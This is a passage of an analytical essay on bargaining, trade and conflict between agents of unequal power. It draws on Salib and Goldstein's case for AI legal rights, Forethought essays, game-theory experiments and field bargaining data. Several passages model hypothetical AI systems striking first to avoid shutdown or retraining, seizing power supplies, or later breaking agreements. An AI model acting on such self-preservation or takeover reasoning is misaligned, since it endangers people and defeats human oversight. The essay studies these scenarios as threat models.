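Under this argument, a bargain is still possible whenever the weaker side has something the stronger side wants and can withhold it if treated badly. Most replies to the argument are attempts to find something that meets these conditions.

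### What the weak can still offer or destroy

The weaker side's ability to do damage may give the stronger side a reason to bargain. Suppose that in version 3 B can burn resources during a fight, so that the fight destroys 30 units in all, whoever wins. The fight is then worth 0.99 × 70 = 69.3 to A and 0.7 to B, and Nash's rule gives B about 15.7 units. B's share has grown tenfold although its chance of winning hasn't changed. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points to retreating armies that burned their own crops, and suggests that people might build a system to destroy resources valuable to AI systems if those systems took over. To ignore such a threat, an AI system would need cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for anyone to respond.

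A stronger agent may also have reason to cooperate with a weaker one that can do useful work, even if the stronger agent is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. Betty takes a full hour but charges only $300, so Alice hires her. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less by doing them.

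An AI system can copy itself, so it may never run short of time in the way Alice does, but it could still run short of computer chips. Suppose a system's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If repairing a server with its own robots takes an hour of chip time, and producing a vaccine formula to trade for a person's repair work takes six minutes, the trade leaves 54 more minutes for finding primes. The better the system is at finding primes, the more it gains from the trade.

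The argument fails if the work uses up the resource the system is short of. People need energy to live. A system short of energy would do the repairs itself, because it wastes less energy than people do, and it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more powerful system might build fusion reactors, which would end the energy shortage and leave chips as the limit.

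A more serious weakness is that the theory of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, while a strong agent also has the option of conquest. If B's work is worth 3 units a year to A after wages, but A could get 5 units a year by building on B's land, A does better to take the land. Even chips need land, metals and energy to make. Where A does better to trade, the theory shows only that some wage exists that both prefer to no trade, which may not be a good wage for B.

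### When the strong are not sure of their strength

Doubt about who would win can also protect the weak. Suppose B in version 3 has an untested weapon, and both sides think it has a 10% chance of working. If it works, A's chance of winning falls to 0.5 and the fight destroys 40 units, so fighting is worth 30 to each. If it doesn't, nothing changes. On average, fighting is now worth about 91.2 to A and 3.9 to B. B can therefore get up to 8.8 units by agreement, over four times its previous maximum.

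The protection is much weaker if B knows whether the weapon works and A doesn't. A could guarantee peace by offering B 30 units, which would leave A with 70. Instead, A offers about 1 unit and fights if B refuses, because this gives A about 92 units on average. B then gets 1 unit, just as before, if its weapon doesn't work, and goes to war if it does.

Shared doubt about whether the weapon works may not last either. An augmented A would be good at finding out, and would have a reason to do so before agreeing to anything.

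### Can legal rights make trade pay?

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to use law to create the conditions for trade while people and AI systems can still hurt each other. They consider systems with roughly human ability and goals their makers didn't intend. Today a company owns its AI system and may switch it off or retrain it, and the state will back the company. A system that wants to pursue its own goals therefore has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike before it does.

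The article models this as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Promises to leave AI systems running would be no more credible, and they require people to give something up without getting anything in return.

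Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then sell a vaccine for computing time. In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, while an attack could win 5,000 but would end all further trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have won by attacking.

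This sum treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would simply mean that more trades were needed, which is true only if the agents are very patient. If each trade is worth δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so attacking a peaceful partner is still better. How patient the agents must be depends on how often they trade. If they trade daily, they need to value next year at about 80% of this year, but if they trade once a year, they need to value it at more than 99.94%.

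Even when both sides gain from trade, the rights only turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side will still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help with this problem too, by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports the link between trade and peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies associating trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. These results come from groups of people who could seriously harm each other, so they are weak evidence of how Hume's creatures would fare.

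Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful system would have no reason to cooperate. This is a problem for the proposal, because a system with property could buy the means to become that powerful. They suggest withdrawing its rights if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous. They also argue that without rights the conflict would come immediately, so rights would at worst delay it. A delay could still be harmful, since people might have won the earlier war and would lose the later one.

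### Unlimited wants leave less to trade

Two equally strong agents may also have little to gain from each other, depending on what they want. By contrast, Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a case where trade works very well. A multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

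Trade is easy here because the collector and the owners want different things. It is also easy when one side's wants are limited. Suppose A and B each securely hold 50 units, and B has no use for more than 30. B can trade the other 20 to A for almost anything. If both want every unit, and all units are alike, they have nothing to exchange.

The two sides can also benefit from trading risk when only one side's wants are unlimited. In an example from Forethought's essay on early agreements, Annie and Bob have an equal chance of both receiving 100 units or both receiving 10. Annie values every unit equally. Bob cares about proportions, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to him as going from 1 to 10, and his gamble is worth the same to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if they are both rich, and she agrees to give him 8 if they are both poor. The deal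 raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66 and makes Bob's gamble worth a guaranteed 35.5 units to him. If Bob also valued every unit equally, no such deal could help them both.

Two agents with unlimited wants can still gain from cooperating if the same resources can serve both their goals. One group might want a future full of bliss and another a future full of wisdom, and they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. But when each goal has a very particular ideal, a compromise may be poor by both standards. This problem can be worse when the goals are similar. Two groups that worship different gods can't honour both in the same act, and either group might gain more by trading with environmentalists than with the other.

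These gains are also limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that two such traders with equal resources can at most double what they get, and only if they find something that serves both goals almost perfectly. In general, an agent with a share s of the resources can multiply its results by at most 1/s. The agents that made paperclips and thumbtacks from two regions of material did fairly well by this standard, since each went from 75 to 100. But an agent that controls 98% of the resources can gain only about 2%, so a very strong agent with unlimited wants has very little reason to trade.

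Augmented agents may be more likely than people to have unlimited wants. People value most of what they buy for themselves less as they get more of it. Once an agent is rich enough to satisfy wants like these, it will spend the rest of its wealth on wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies for their own sake. Agents with unlimited wants may also take bigger risks to acquire resources, and could end up controlling most of them.

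Peace is still just as valuable. Even though A and B both have unlimited wants in version 1, they save 20 units by not fighting.

### How threats can cancel the gains

Trade could even leave an agent worse off than if it had never met the other, because agents that can make deals can also make threats. In another example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he complies, she spends the resources on things he thinks worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result is even worse by his standards.

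A few carried-out threats could destroy more value than a lot of trade creates. Suppose trade raises what Bob gets from 50 units of value to 60, but Alice carries out a threat by using one unit of resources to produce something he considers as bad as 20 units of his favourite good are good. Bob ends up with 40, less than he had without trade. The damage is greatest for agents that care more about preventing bad things than about producing good ones. Agents unwilling to make threats may also lose their resources to those that make them.

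Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats, and it is hard to estimate how often augmented agents would carry them out. They doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. A group that expects to profit from threats has a reason to oppose such a system.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Two agents can gain at most a little from trade, but a large number of agents can gain a great deal if they share a goal, even one they care about only weakly. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and cares nothing for other people's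 simulations.

Without an agreement, each person uses their galaxy to simulate themselves. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much per galaxy, so the outcome is worth a thousand times as much to them. This doesn't require anyone to care about other people's interests. A self-interested agent can want happy civilisations to exist, even if it wants copies of itself much more.

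A larger example includes ordinary comforts, which matter less the more of them a person has. In it, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values their own simulations five billion times as much as the shared good.

| | One dictator | No coordination | Full coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts | $400 | $400 each | $100 each |
| Own simulations | the rest | $9,600 each | nothing |
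| Shared good | nothing | nothing | $9,900 each |

On the scale that Forethought uses for these preferences, coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505.

The result depends heavily on the number of agents. If n agents have equal resources and each values its private goal k times as much as the shared one, the agreement multiplies what each gets by n/k. If k is 1,000, each of a million people gets a thousand times as much, while each of two agents loses 99.8%. The counterargument is therefore strong for a large population and weak for a few very powerful agents.

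When there are many agents, each would like the others to contribute in its place. A person who secretly kept their galaxy for simulations would lose only a millionth of the shared good and gain almost the full value of the simulations. Forethought thinks voluntary contracts would struggle to prevent this even among superintelligent agents, some of which might alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good and so have no reason to contribute. It is more hopeful about governments that can tax people to fund things they vote for, but that requires an authority stronger than any of the agents.

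Agents might not need such an authority if they treated their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere would do. An agent that kept its galaxy would then expect the others to keep theirs, so it could not expect to benefit from their contributions while making none. This works only for agents that accept this reasoning and believe enough others resemble them.

People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to the nation at 0.01 and the universal good at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to this person as cooperating with all ten billion people. Some agents might not respond to the gains from cooperation at all. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes however much good each dollar does, and agents like that wouldn't contribute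 more if others agreed to match them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

If an agent would have no reason to share once it is very strong, others have a better chance of getting it to agree to share before then. Forethought considers two great powers, each with an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both care about proportional gains and losses, as Bob did, so each values this gamble as much as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets about 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

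They could agree on a very unequal division and still both be better off, since any share above 1% beats the gamble. As one side pulls ahead, the range narrows:

- If one side's chance of winning is 0.9, an equal split is still better for both than the gamble.
- Above about 0.925, the stronger side would rather take its chances than accept half.
- At 0.99, it demands at least 91% of the total, and the weaker side would settle for about 1 unit.

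Waiting therefore tends to destroy value. If news is about to move the odds from even to 90:10 in either direction, the amount left after giving both sides the least they would accept will fall from 9,800 units to about 6,000. Forethought shows that this amount shrinks on average from any starting odds. A side that is ahead may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

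The proposal depends on how the two sides feel about risk. If they valued every unit equally, as Dafoe thought an AI system might, each would value the gamble at about 5,000 units and gain nothing from agreeing to share. They would need another reason to agree, such as avoiding a destructive race or war. The proposal therefore works best for agents with limited wants, and these were already the easiest to trade with.

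The harder problem comes once the agents know which of them has won. The winner can keep the agreement and have 5,000 units or break it and have 10,000, and it no longer fears ending up with 1, which was its reason for signing. Sanctions and a bad reputation can't deter an agent that is about to control everything. The same failure of commitment makes a declining power attack early, and a loser that foresees the winner breaking the agreement has little reason to rely on it.

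Forethought discusses several ways to make the winner keep the agreement. The two sides could grow at the same pace, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations, so that neither gets far enough ahead to abandon the agreement. The treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences similarly kept both sides vulnerable. Growing at the same pace would not work if one side could develop a decisive technology in secret. A shorter agreement would require less of both sides, but they might race for the stronger position as it neared expiry.

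Each side could also hand control of some weapons to an AI system that would punish its own side for cheating, or they could build a joint force strong enough to police them both. Either arrangement would have to be in place before one side pulled ahead, so nobody would yet have tested it against an agent strong enough to profit from breaking it.

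## Experiments on intelligence, fairness and cooperation in people

Economists have studied whether more intelligent people cooperate more when their interests partly conflict. More intelligent people usually do cooperate more when they expect to meet the same person again.

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments with students at many universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But students at different universities also differ in other ways, such as wealth and upbringing, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

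In *Average Player Traits as Predictors of Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) had pairs of people play ten rounds of the game and gave each player Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns. A pair's average score reliably predicted how often the two cooperated, but it predicted their earnings less strongly.

### Sorting players by ability

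Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) recruited a total of 792 students at the University of Warwick for the experiments in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. In the main experiments, everyone took a version of Raven's test on the first day. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest played in another. The researchers did not tell the students how they had formed the groups.

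In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round the game continued with probability 0.75, so a pair played four rounds on average. Each player then began a new game with a new partner, and play continued this way for 45 minutes.

The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. The high scorers' cooperation rate then rose to between 80 and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. By the end, 44% of the low scorers were always defecting. They earned about 29 points a round, when they could have earned about 36 by cooperating with partners who cooperated.

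The high scorers were not simply nicer, since they were no more likely than the low scorers to say that they cooperated because it was right or felt good. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session where it rose.

The payoffs help explain why the chance of another round mattered so much. Suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. When the chance of another round is 0.75, the second strategy earns more on average if at least 17% of partners also use it. When the chance is 0.5, at least 39% must use it. By the end of the shorter games, the high scorers were at about that threshold and the low scorers were well below it.

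Proto and colleagues also tried three other games, with a continuation probability of 0.75. In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different meeting places but get nothing if they fail to meet, so the fair solution is to alternate between the two places. A second version adds a compromise worth 48 to each player, which either can exploit to get 52, leaving the other with 12.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a good pattern | Difference between high and low scorers |
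|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | High scorers cooperated far more |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 points | High scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | none | None: both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so |
| Battle of the sexes | none | Both groups met equally often, but high scorers took turns more |

Ability therefore mattered most when players had to give up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later. Proto and colleagues compare the low scorers' lapses to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. After a round of mutual cooperation, low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect, although none of the strategies identified in the data made this worthwhile.

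Augmented agents would presumably make very few such lapses. But these games left out most of the obstacles central to theories of conflict. Everyone knew the payoffs, nobody's strength was about to change, and the best joint outcome gave both players the same amount, so players in the prisoner's dilemma had no reason to argue about what was fair.

The researchers also sorted some players by personality. Groups of more agreeable people initially cooperated about 10 percentage points more, but the difference later became small. Groups of more conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious about trusting a partner. These results fit Dafoe's distinction between being nice and being good at cooperating.

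### Mixed groups and the cost of mistakes

People rarely deal only with others of similar ability, so *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by ability with mixed groups. The 214 participants, in Heidelberg, played the same prisoner's dilemma.

In the first 20 games, cooperation in the mixed groups was about 10 percentage points lower than among high scorers and 22 points higher than among low scorers when each played separately. The gap with the high scorers later stopped being statistically significant, while the gap with the low scorers remained. Mixing raised total earnings and benefited the low scorers, but the high scorers earned less.

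In mixed groups, high scorers were also less likely to cooperate in the round after a partner defected than they were when playing among themselves. The researchers attribute this to mistakes, meaning choices that differ from what a player's strategy requires. They estimated that in separate groups, low scorers made mistakes 7.1% of the time and high scorers 2.8%. If mistakes are independent, two players who each make them 2.8% of the time have about an 80% chance of getting through four rounds without one, compared with about 55% for two players who each make them 7.1% of the time.

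A mistaken defection can do lasting damage, because a partner who responds to any defection by defecting for the rest of the game will cooperate again only by mistake. Proto and colleagues modelled a population whose members gradually switch to whichever strategy is doing best. As mistakes become more common, more of the possible starting mixes of strategies lead to everyone always defecting.

Even in this model, agents that never made mistakes could get stuck in mutual defection if they started there. They would need some way to switch to cooperation together, such as a conditional commitment.

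In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. Coordination also fell in a battle of the sexes where the two meeting places were worth similar amounts, because more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Uneven, visible augmentation could have a similar effect.

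### When people play only once

Retaliation can't support cooperation between strangers who will never meet again. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013) reports that more intelligent people are less likely to cooperate when the game is played only once. One would expect this if intelligence helps people see where their own interests lie, because those interests favour cooperation in the repeated game and defection in the single game.

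In a trust game, one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. A self-interested second player would return nothing, so a self-interested first player should send nothing. But Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Stephen Burks and others in which people with higher test scores sent more. As second players, they returned more to those who had sent a lot and less to those who had not. They may have sent more because they better understood how people behave, since sending money pays if enough partners reward it.

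Very skilled reasoning could undermine cooperation in repeated games if the players know which round will be the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In the centipede game, two players alternately choose whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or let it grow. By the same reasoning, the first player should take the money immediately, although both players would do better by waiting.

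In the centipede game, two players take turns either ending the game or passing, which lets the total payoff grow. Backward reasoning predicts that the first player will end the game immediately, wasting the possible gains. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that chess players, who are trained in this kind of reasoning, came closer to that prediction than other people did. Steven Levitt and colleagues later found that expert chess players almost never followed it, though many could reason backwards in a simpler game. Evidently, people who are skilled at such reasoning don't always act on it. Strictly self-interested agents that all knew one another to be rational would have less reason to pass, unless they could make binding commitments.

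### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Neither player has private information, so if both care only about money, the first should offer almost nothing and the second should accept.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders were less likely to reject larger offers.

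A selfish proposer may still make a generous offer. Suppose responders accept 95% of offers of two-fifths but only half of offers of one-fifth. A proposer who cares only about money expects to keep 57% of the total by offering two-fifths and 40% by offering one-fifth. The responders' willingness to give up money protects them, much as a policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers would.

Strictly self-interested agents might lack that protection. Many people refuse a low offer because it offends them, even when nobody will find out. A self-interested agent would accept the offer unless it had visibly committed to refusing. Such agents might therefore waste less than 16% of their opportunities but divide the rest much less equally.

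Larger sums shift behavior in the same direction. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that as the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused less often. But most laboratory stakes are small. In the Heidelberg experiment, a point was worth 0.004 euros, so a player gained less than one cent by defecting against a cooperative partner. It is hard to infer from such choices what people would do with a fortune or a country at stake, let alone what augmented agents would do.

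### What bargainers know about each other's prizes

In 1982 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published an experiment on how information affects bargaining. Two players bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they failed to agree, neither could win anything.

This design removes the effect of attitudes to risk. Each player can win only a fixed prize or nothing, so expected utility rises linearly with the number of tickets. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule are scale invariant, so the size of the prizes doesn't affect them. Under both, each player gets 50 tickets, whatever the players know about the prizes.

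When the player with the $5 prize did not know about the other player's $20 prize, the pairs mostly agreed on equal numbers of tickets. When that player did know, agreements clustered around two divisions. Some pairs still agreed on about 50 tickets each, while others gave about 20 to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the player with the $5 prize, so that both could expect to win about $4.

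The talks failed most often when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes but the players did not all know who knew what. A plausible explanation is that this player asked for more tickets to equalise the winnings, while the other could not tell an honest appeal to fairness from a bluff.

Some information about the prizes did not have this effect. In a related experiment, Roth and colleagues stated the prizes in chips that the two players could exchange for money at different rates. Players who knew only how many chips the other could win mostly ignored that information and divided the tickets equally. People seem to share the idea that equal amounts of money are fair, but not that equal numbers of chips are.

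Augmented agents that knew exactly what the others knew would avoid the bluffing problem. But fuller information gave people a second standard of fairness, and each standard favoured one side. Agents with very different goals might have no shared standard, such as equal money, to appeal to, or they might discover many more standards than people do and disagree about which to use.

### Believing one's own case

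People also tend to judge fairness in their own favour. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and several colleagues studied this using evidence from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and another the driver, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they did not agree, a judge's award applied.

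Before negotiating, the participants privately predicted the award and earned a bonus if their guess was accurate. When they learned their roles before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading the evidence, the gap fell to about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

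Both sides had identical documents but reached different estimates because they read the documents with different interests in mind. Harsanyi's view that the same information leads rational agents to the same estimate therefore did not hold for these people.

Greater ability might remove this bias by helping people weigh all the evidence, or strengthen it by helping them find better arguments for the side they already favour. In a 2013 review of research on "myside bias", the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's existing opinions, the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported that it had very little relation to intelligence. So within the human range, greater intelligence seems neither to remove the bias nor to make it consistently worse.

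Warning people about the bias had little effect, apparently because they expected only their opponents to suffer from it. But when Babcock and colleagues asked people to list the weaknesses of their own case, failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Augmented agents could do this routinely. They could also have copies of themselves read the evidence before learning which side they were on, which was the other remedy that worked in the experiment. However, if an agent benefited from sincerely believing its own case because this made its demands more credible, it would have a reason to avoid both methods.

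### Would enhancement raise cooperation?

Anomaly and Jones (2020), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*, use the experiments with repeated games to support a more general argument. They propose that raising a population's average intelligence, perhaps up to some threshold, would make its members better off, partly because they would cooperate more. Enhancing one person would therefore benefit others too. They focus mainly on parents who might influence their children's genes, but the reasoning would apply to other ways of enhancing people.

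Anomaly and Jones argue that more intelligent pairs and groups tend to cooperate more, though they accept that intelligent individuals are not nicer as a rule. They cite four experiments on whether a pair's average intelligence predicts cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The relationship was positive in all four and statistically significant in three. They attribute it to "Coasian intelligence", the ability to see that the best way to profit from others is often to make them better off.

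They also argue that intelligent people are more patient, which makes the threat of future retaliation matter more to them. They cite studies in which countries with higher average test scores had better economic institutions. This comparison between countries is the weakest part of the argument, because good government can also raise test scores by improving schools.

The Heidelberg experiment supports the claim that one person's ability benefits others. Low scorers cooperated more and earned more when they played with high scorers. But the high scorers would have earned more if they had played only with each other, so the people whose ability benefits a group may have reason to leave it.

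Other results limit the argument. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, intelligence was associated with more defection. Patience helps when both sides fear retaliation, but in Fearon's model of shifting power it makes a declining side more willing to attack. Coase's theorem assumes that bargaining is easy, so it gives no reason to think that more intelligent people would overcome private information or the temptation to join rival coalitions.

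Enhancement could also change what people want, though that differs from augmentation that leaves their goals unchanged. *Moral Enhancement* simulates 100 agents that can alter how much they care about others, mostly by imitating agents who seem successful. In one test, a selfish agent surrounded by agents with typical human preferences would get more for itself by caring more about others, because this made mutually beneficial cooperation more likely. The results did not differ significantly between agents that chose their moves by a simple average and agents that calculated an equilibrium. However, the agents act as if they know one another's preferences, so the model leaves out the problem of agents pretending to care more than they do.

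All these experiments also cover a very narrow range of ability. The Heidelberg players had estimated IQs between 76 and 127. Above that range, the benefits of intelligence might level off, since a group that already cooperates 90% of the time has little left to gain in a simple game. New abilities might matter more than further improvements in existing ones.

Players in the repeated games could not read each other's minds, sign binding contracts or build a joint successor. They had to rely on retaliation, so the results may understate how well augmented agents could cooperate. But more intelligent players also could not invent a weapon, threaten a partner or seize everyone's points. The experiments measured only how intelligence affects people's choices between cooperating and defecting.

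## The record of expert bargainers outside the laboratory

Car dealers, oil companies and governments bargain over much larger stakes than students in an experiment, often with expert advice and long experience. Their records give a rough idea of the gains that skilled, self-interested parties achieve when no researcher has simplified the problem.

### Used cars by telephone

American car dealers buy much of their stock at wholesale auctions, which handle about 15 million cars a year. The seller of each car sets a secret minimum price. If the highest bid falls short of it, the auction house usually telephones the seller, who can accept the bid, walk away or make a counteroffer. If the seller makes a counteroffer, the house calls the bidder, and the offers go back and forth until one side accepts or gives up. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000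 attempts to sell cars this way, including those that failed, at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010.

To work out what the bargainers missed, Larsen had to estimate what the cars were worth to each side. The auction prices are evidence of what buyers would pay, since a bidder should stay in until the price reaches what the car is worth to them. For sellers, Larsen assumed only that those who accept an offer value the car at no more than the offer, and that those who walk away value it at no less. The share of sellers who value a car below a given offer must then lie between the share who accept the offer and the share who don't walk away. For an offer $1,000 below what a car's features would predict, this share was between 56% and 80%.

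This method doesn't require a theory of how people haggle, but it gives ranges instead of exact figures:

| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by banks, rental firms and other large institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Average loss per negotiation | $422–1,139 | $223–834 |
| Failed talks in which both sides could have gained | 49–64% | 58–69% |

The professionals therefore captured roughly four-fifths of the available gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem explains very little of the loss. Larsen calculated that for cars sold by dealers, the best procedure possible when valuations are private would fall only $9 to $59 short of perfect efficiency. In most pairs the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, often by a wide margin, so there were few close cases in which such a procedure would miss a worthwhile trade.

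Larsen suggests three other explanations. The dealers may have settled into an inefficient equilibrium, or taking turns to make offers may waste gains however skilled the bargainers are. The theoretically best procedure may also be impractical, because everyone would have to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed and understand why honesty pays. Augmented agents could handle a complicated procedure, but they could still settle into an inefficient equilibrium. Larsen adds that all three problems stem from private information, so agents that could prove what a car was worth to them might avoid most of the loss.

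Some of the loss also seems to come from ordinary differences in mediators' skill. Larsen, Lu and Zhang's *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, another study of wholesale used-car negotiations, found that the most effective telephone mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the least effective. The best mediators did this by helping people agree faster rather than by pushing those who disagreed to keep talking. An augmented mediator could presumably do better.

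Each side's share of the gains depended on its position. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, measured each side's power by comparing its payoff with what it could get by making a single final offer. Buyers and sellers had similar power on average, but sellers had much more when they were manufacturers or when many buyers were competing.

Larsen's estimates of the losses cover only the cars that went on to bargaining after the auction had failed to meet the seller's minimum, so they leave out the easiest sales. But the auction had already picked out the keenest buyer. Larsen estimates that buyers and sellers would lose 39 to 45% of the possible gains if sellers had to bargain with a randomly chosen buyer instead. Two augmented agents with nobody else to deal with would have no auction to select a keen buyer.

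### Meeting halfway

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) examined haggling in more than 25 million eBay listings. A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's model predicts when neither side has private information. Most of the rest ended in delayed agreement or no agreement. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) reported that 37% of eBay negotiations over the median product ended in impasse.

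The eBay bargainers tended to answer concessions with concessions, and to make and accept offers halfway between the last two. If a seller asked for $100 and a buyer offered $60, for example, $80 was an attractive next offer. Backus and colleagues note that existing theories don't explain this habit. Professionals do it too. In *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2024) found it in seven settings, including insurance claims, wholesale used cars and negotiations over trade tariffs. The other side was more likely to accept a halfway offer than other offers, and less likely to leave in response.

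The habit helps because it gives strangers an obvious place to settle, but it also rewards extreme opening demands. In version 1 of the example, where A and B both want every unit, suppose A opens by demanding 68 units and B offers A 48. The halfway point is 58, the same as A's share under Nash's rule. If A opens at 80 instead and B still offers 48, the halfway point rises to 64. Augmented agents would notice this immediately. If each opened with the most extreme demand it could get away with, the halfway point would no longer be a useful guide, and they would need another convention.

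### Oil fields with many owners

In the United States, several firms often hold leases above the same oil field. Under the rule of capture, the oil belongs to whichever firm brings it to the surface, so each firm has a reason to pump quickly before its neighbours drain the field. Pumping too fast lowers the underground pressure, so gas dissolved in the oil escapes, the oil thickens, and much of it stays in the ground permanently.

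The firms can avoid this by letting one of them run the whole field and sharing the net revenue, which is called unitization. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites trade-press estimates from the 1940s that early unitization could raise recovery to between two and five times the usual amount in fields where dissolved gas drives the oil. Yet in 1975 only 20% of oil production in Texas came from fields under a single operator.

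A companion study, *Oil field unitization* (Wiggins and Libecap, 1985), traced most of the failures to disagreements over how much each lease was worth. These values mattered so much because the shares were permanent. Once a field has a single operator, the operator closes some wells and injects water or gas through others, which changes how the oil flows. After that, nobody can tell how much oil each lease would have produced, so the firms can't correct a mistake in the shares.

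Each firm knew most about its own part of the field, and engineers had to guess what the rock was like between wells. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. On the nearby Slaughter field, the firms never reached a complete agreement and instead split the field into 28 areas. To stop oil from moving between these areas, they drilled 427 water-injection wells along the boundaries. These wells, which were unnecessary for production, cost about $156 million.

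Small firms with productive leases were especially likely to hold out. Suppose a field is worth $100 million if the firms unite now and $90 million if they wait. A small firm is offered 2% of the revenue but expects further drilling to show that it deserves 3%. It would get $2 million now or $2.7 million later, so it waits. A firm offered 40% could also gain one percentage point by waiting, but its payoff would fall from $40 million to $36.9 million. The small firm's delay costs the others far more than it gains, but it has no reason to care about their losses. The others could try to pay it to agree, but then every firm would claim that its lease was undervalued.

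The rules for forming a joint operation varied, which allowed Libecap and Wiggins to compare their effects:

| | Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time of agreement | before anyone finds oil | after the firms have developed the field | after the firms have developed the field |
| Consent required | a majority | 63% of operators, weighted by acreage | everyone |
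| Output from fully unitized fields, 1950 | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Output from fully unitized fields, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

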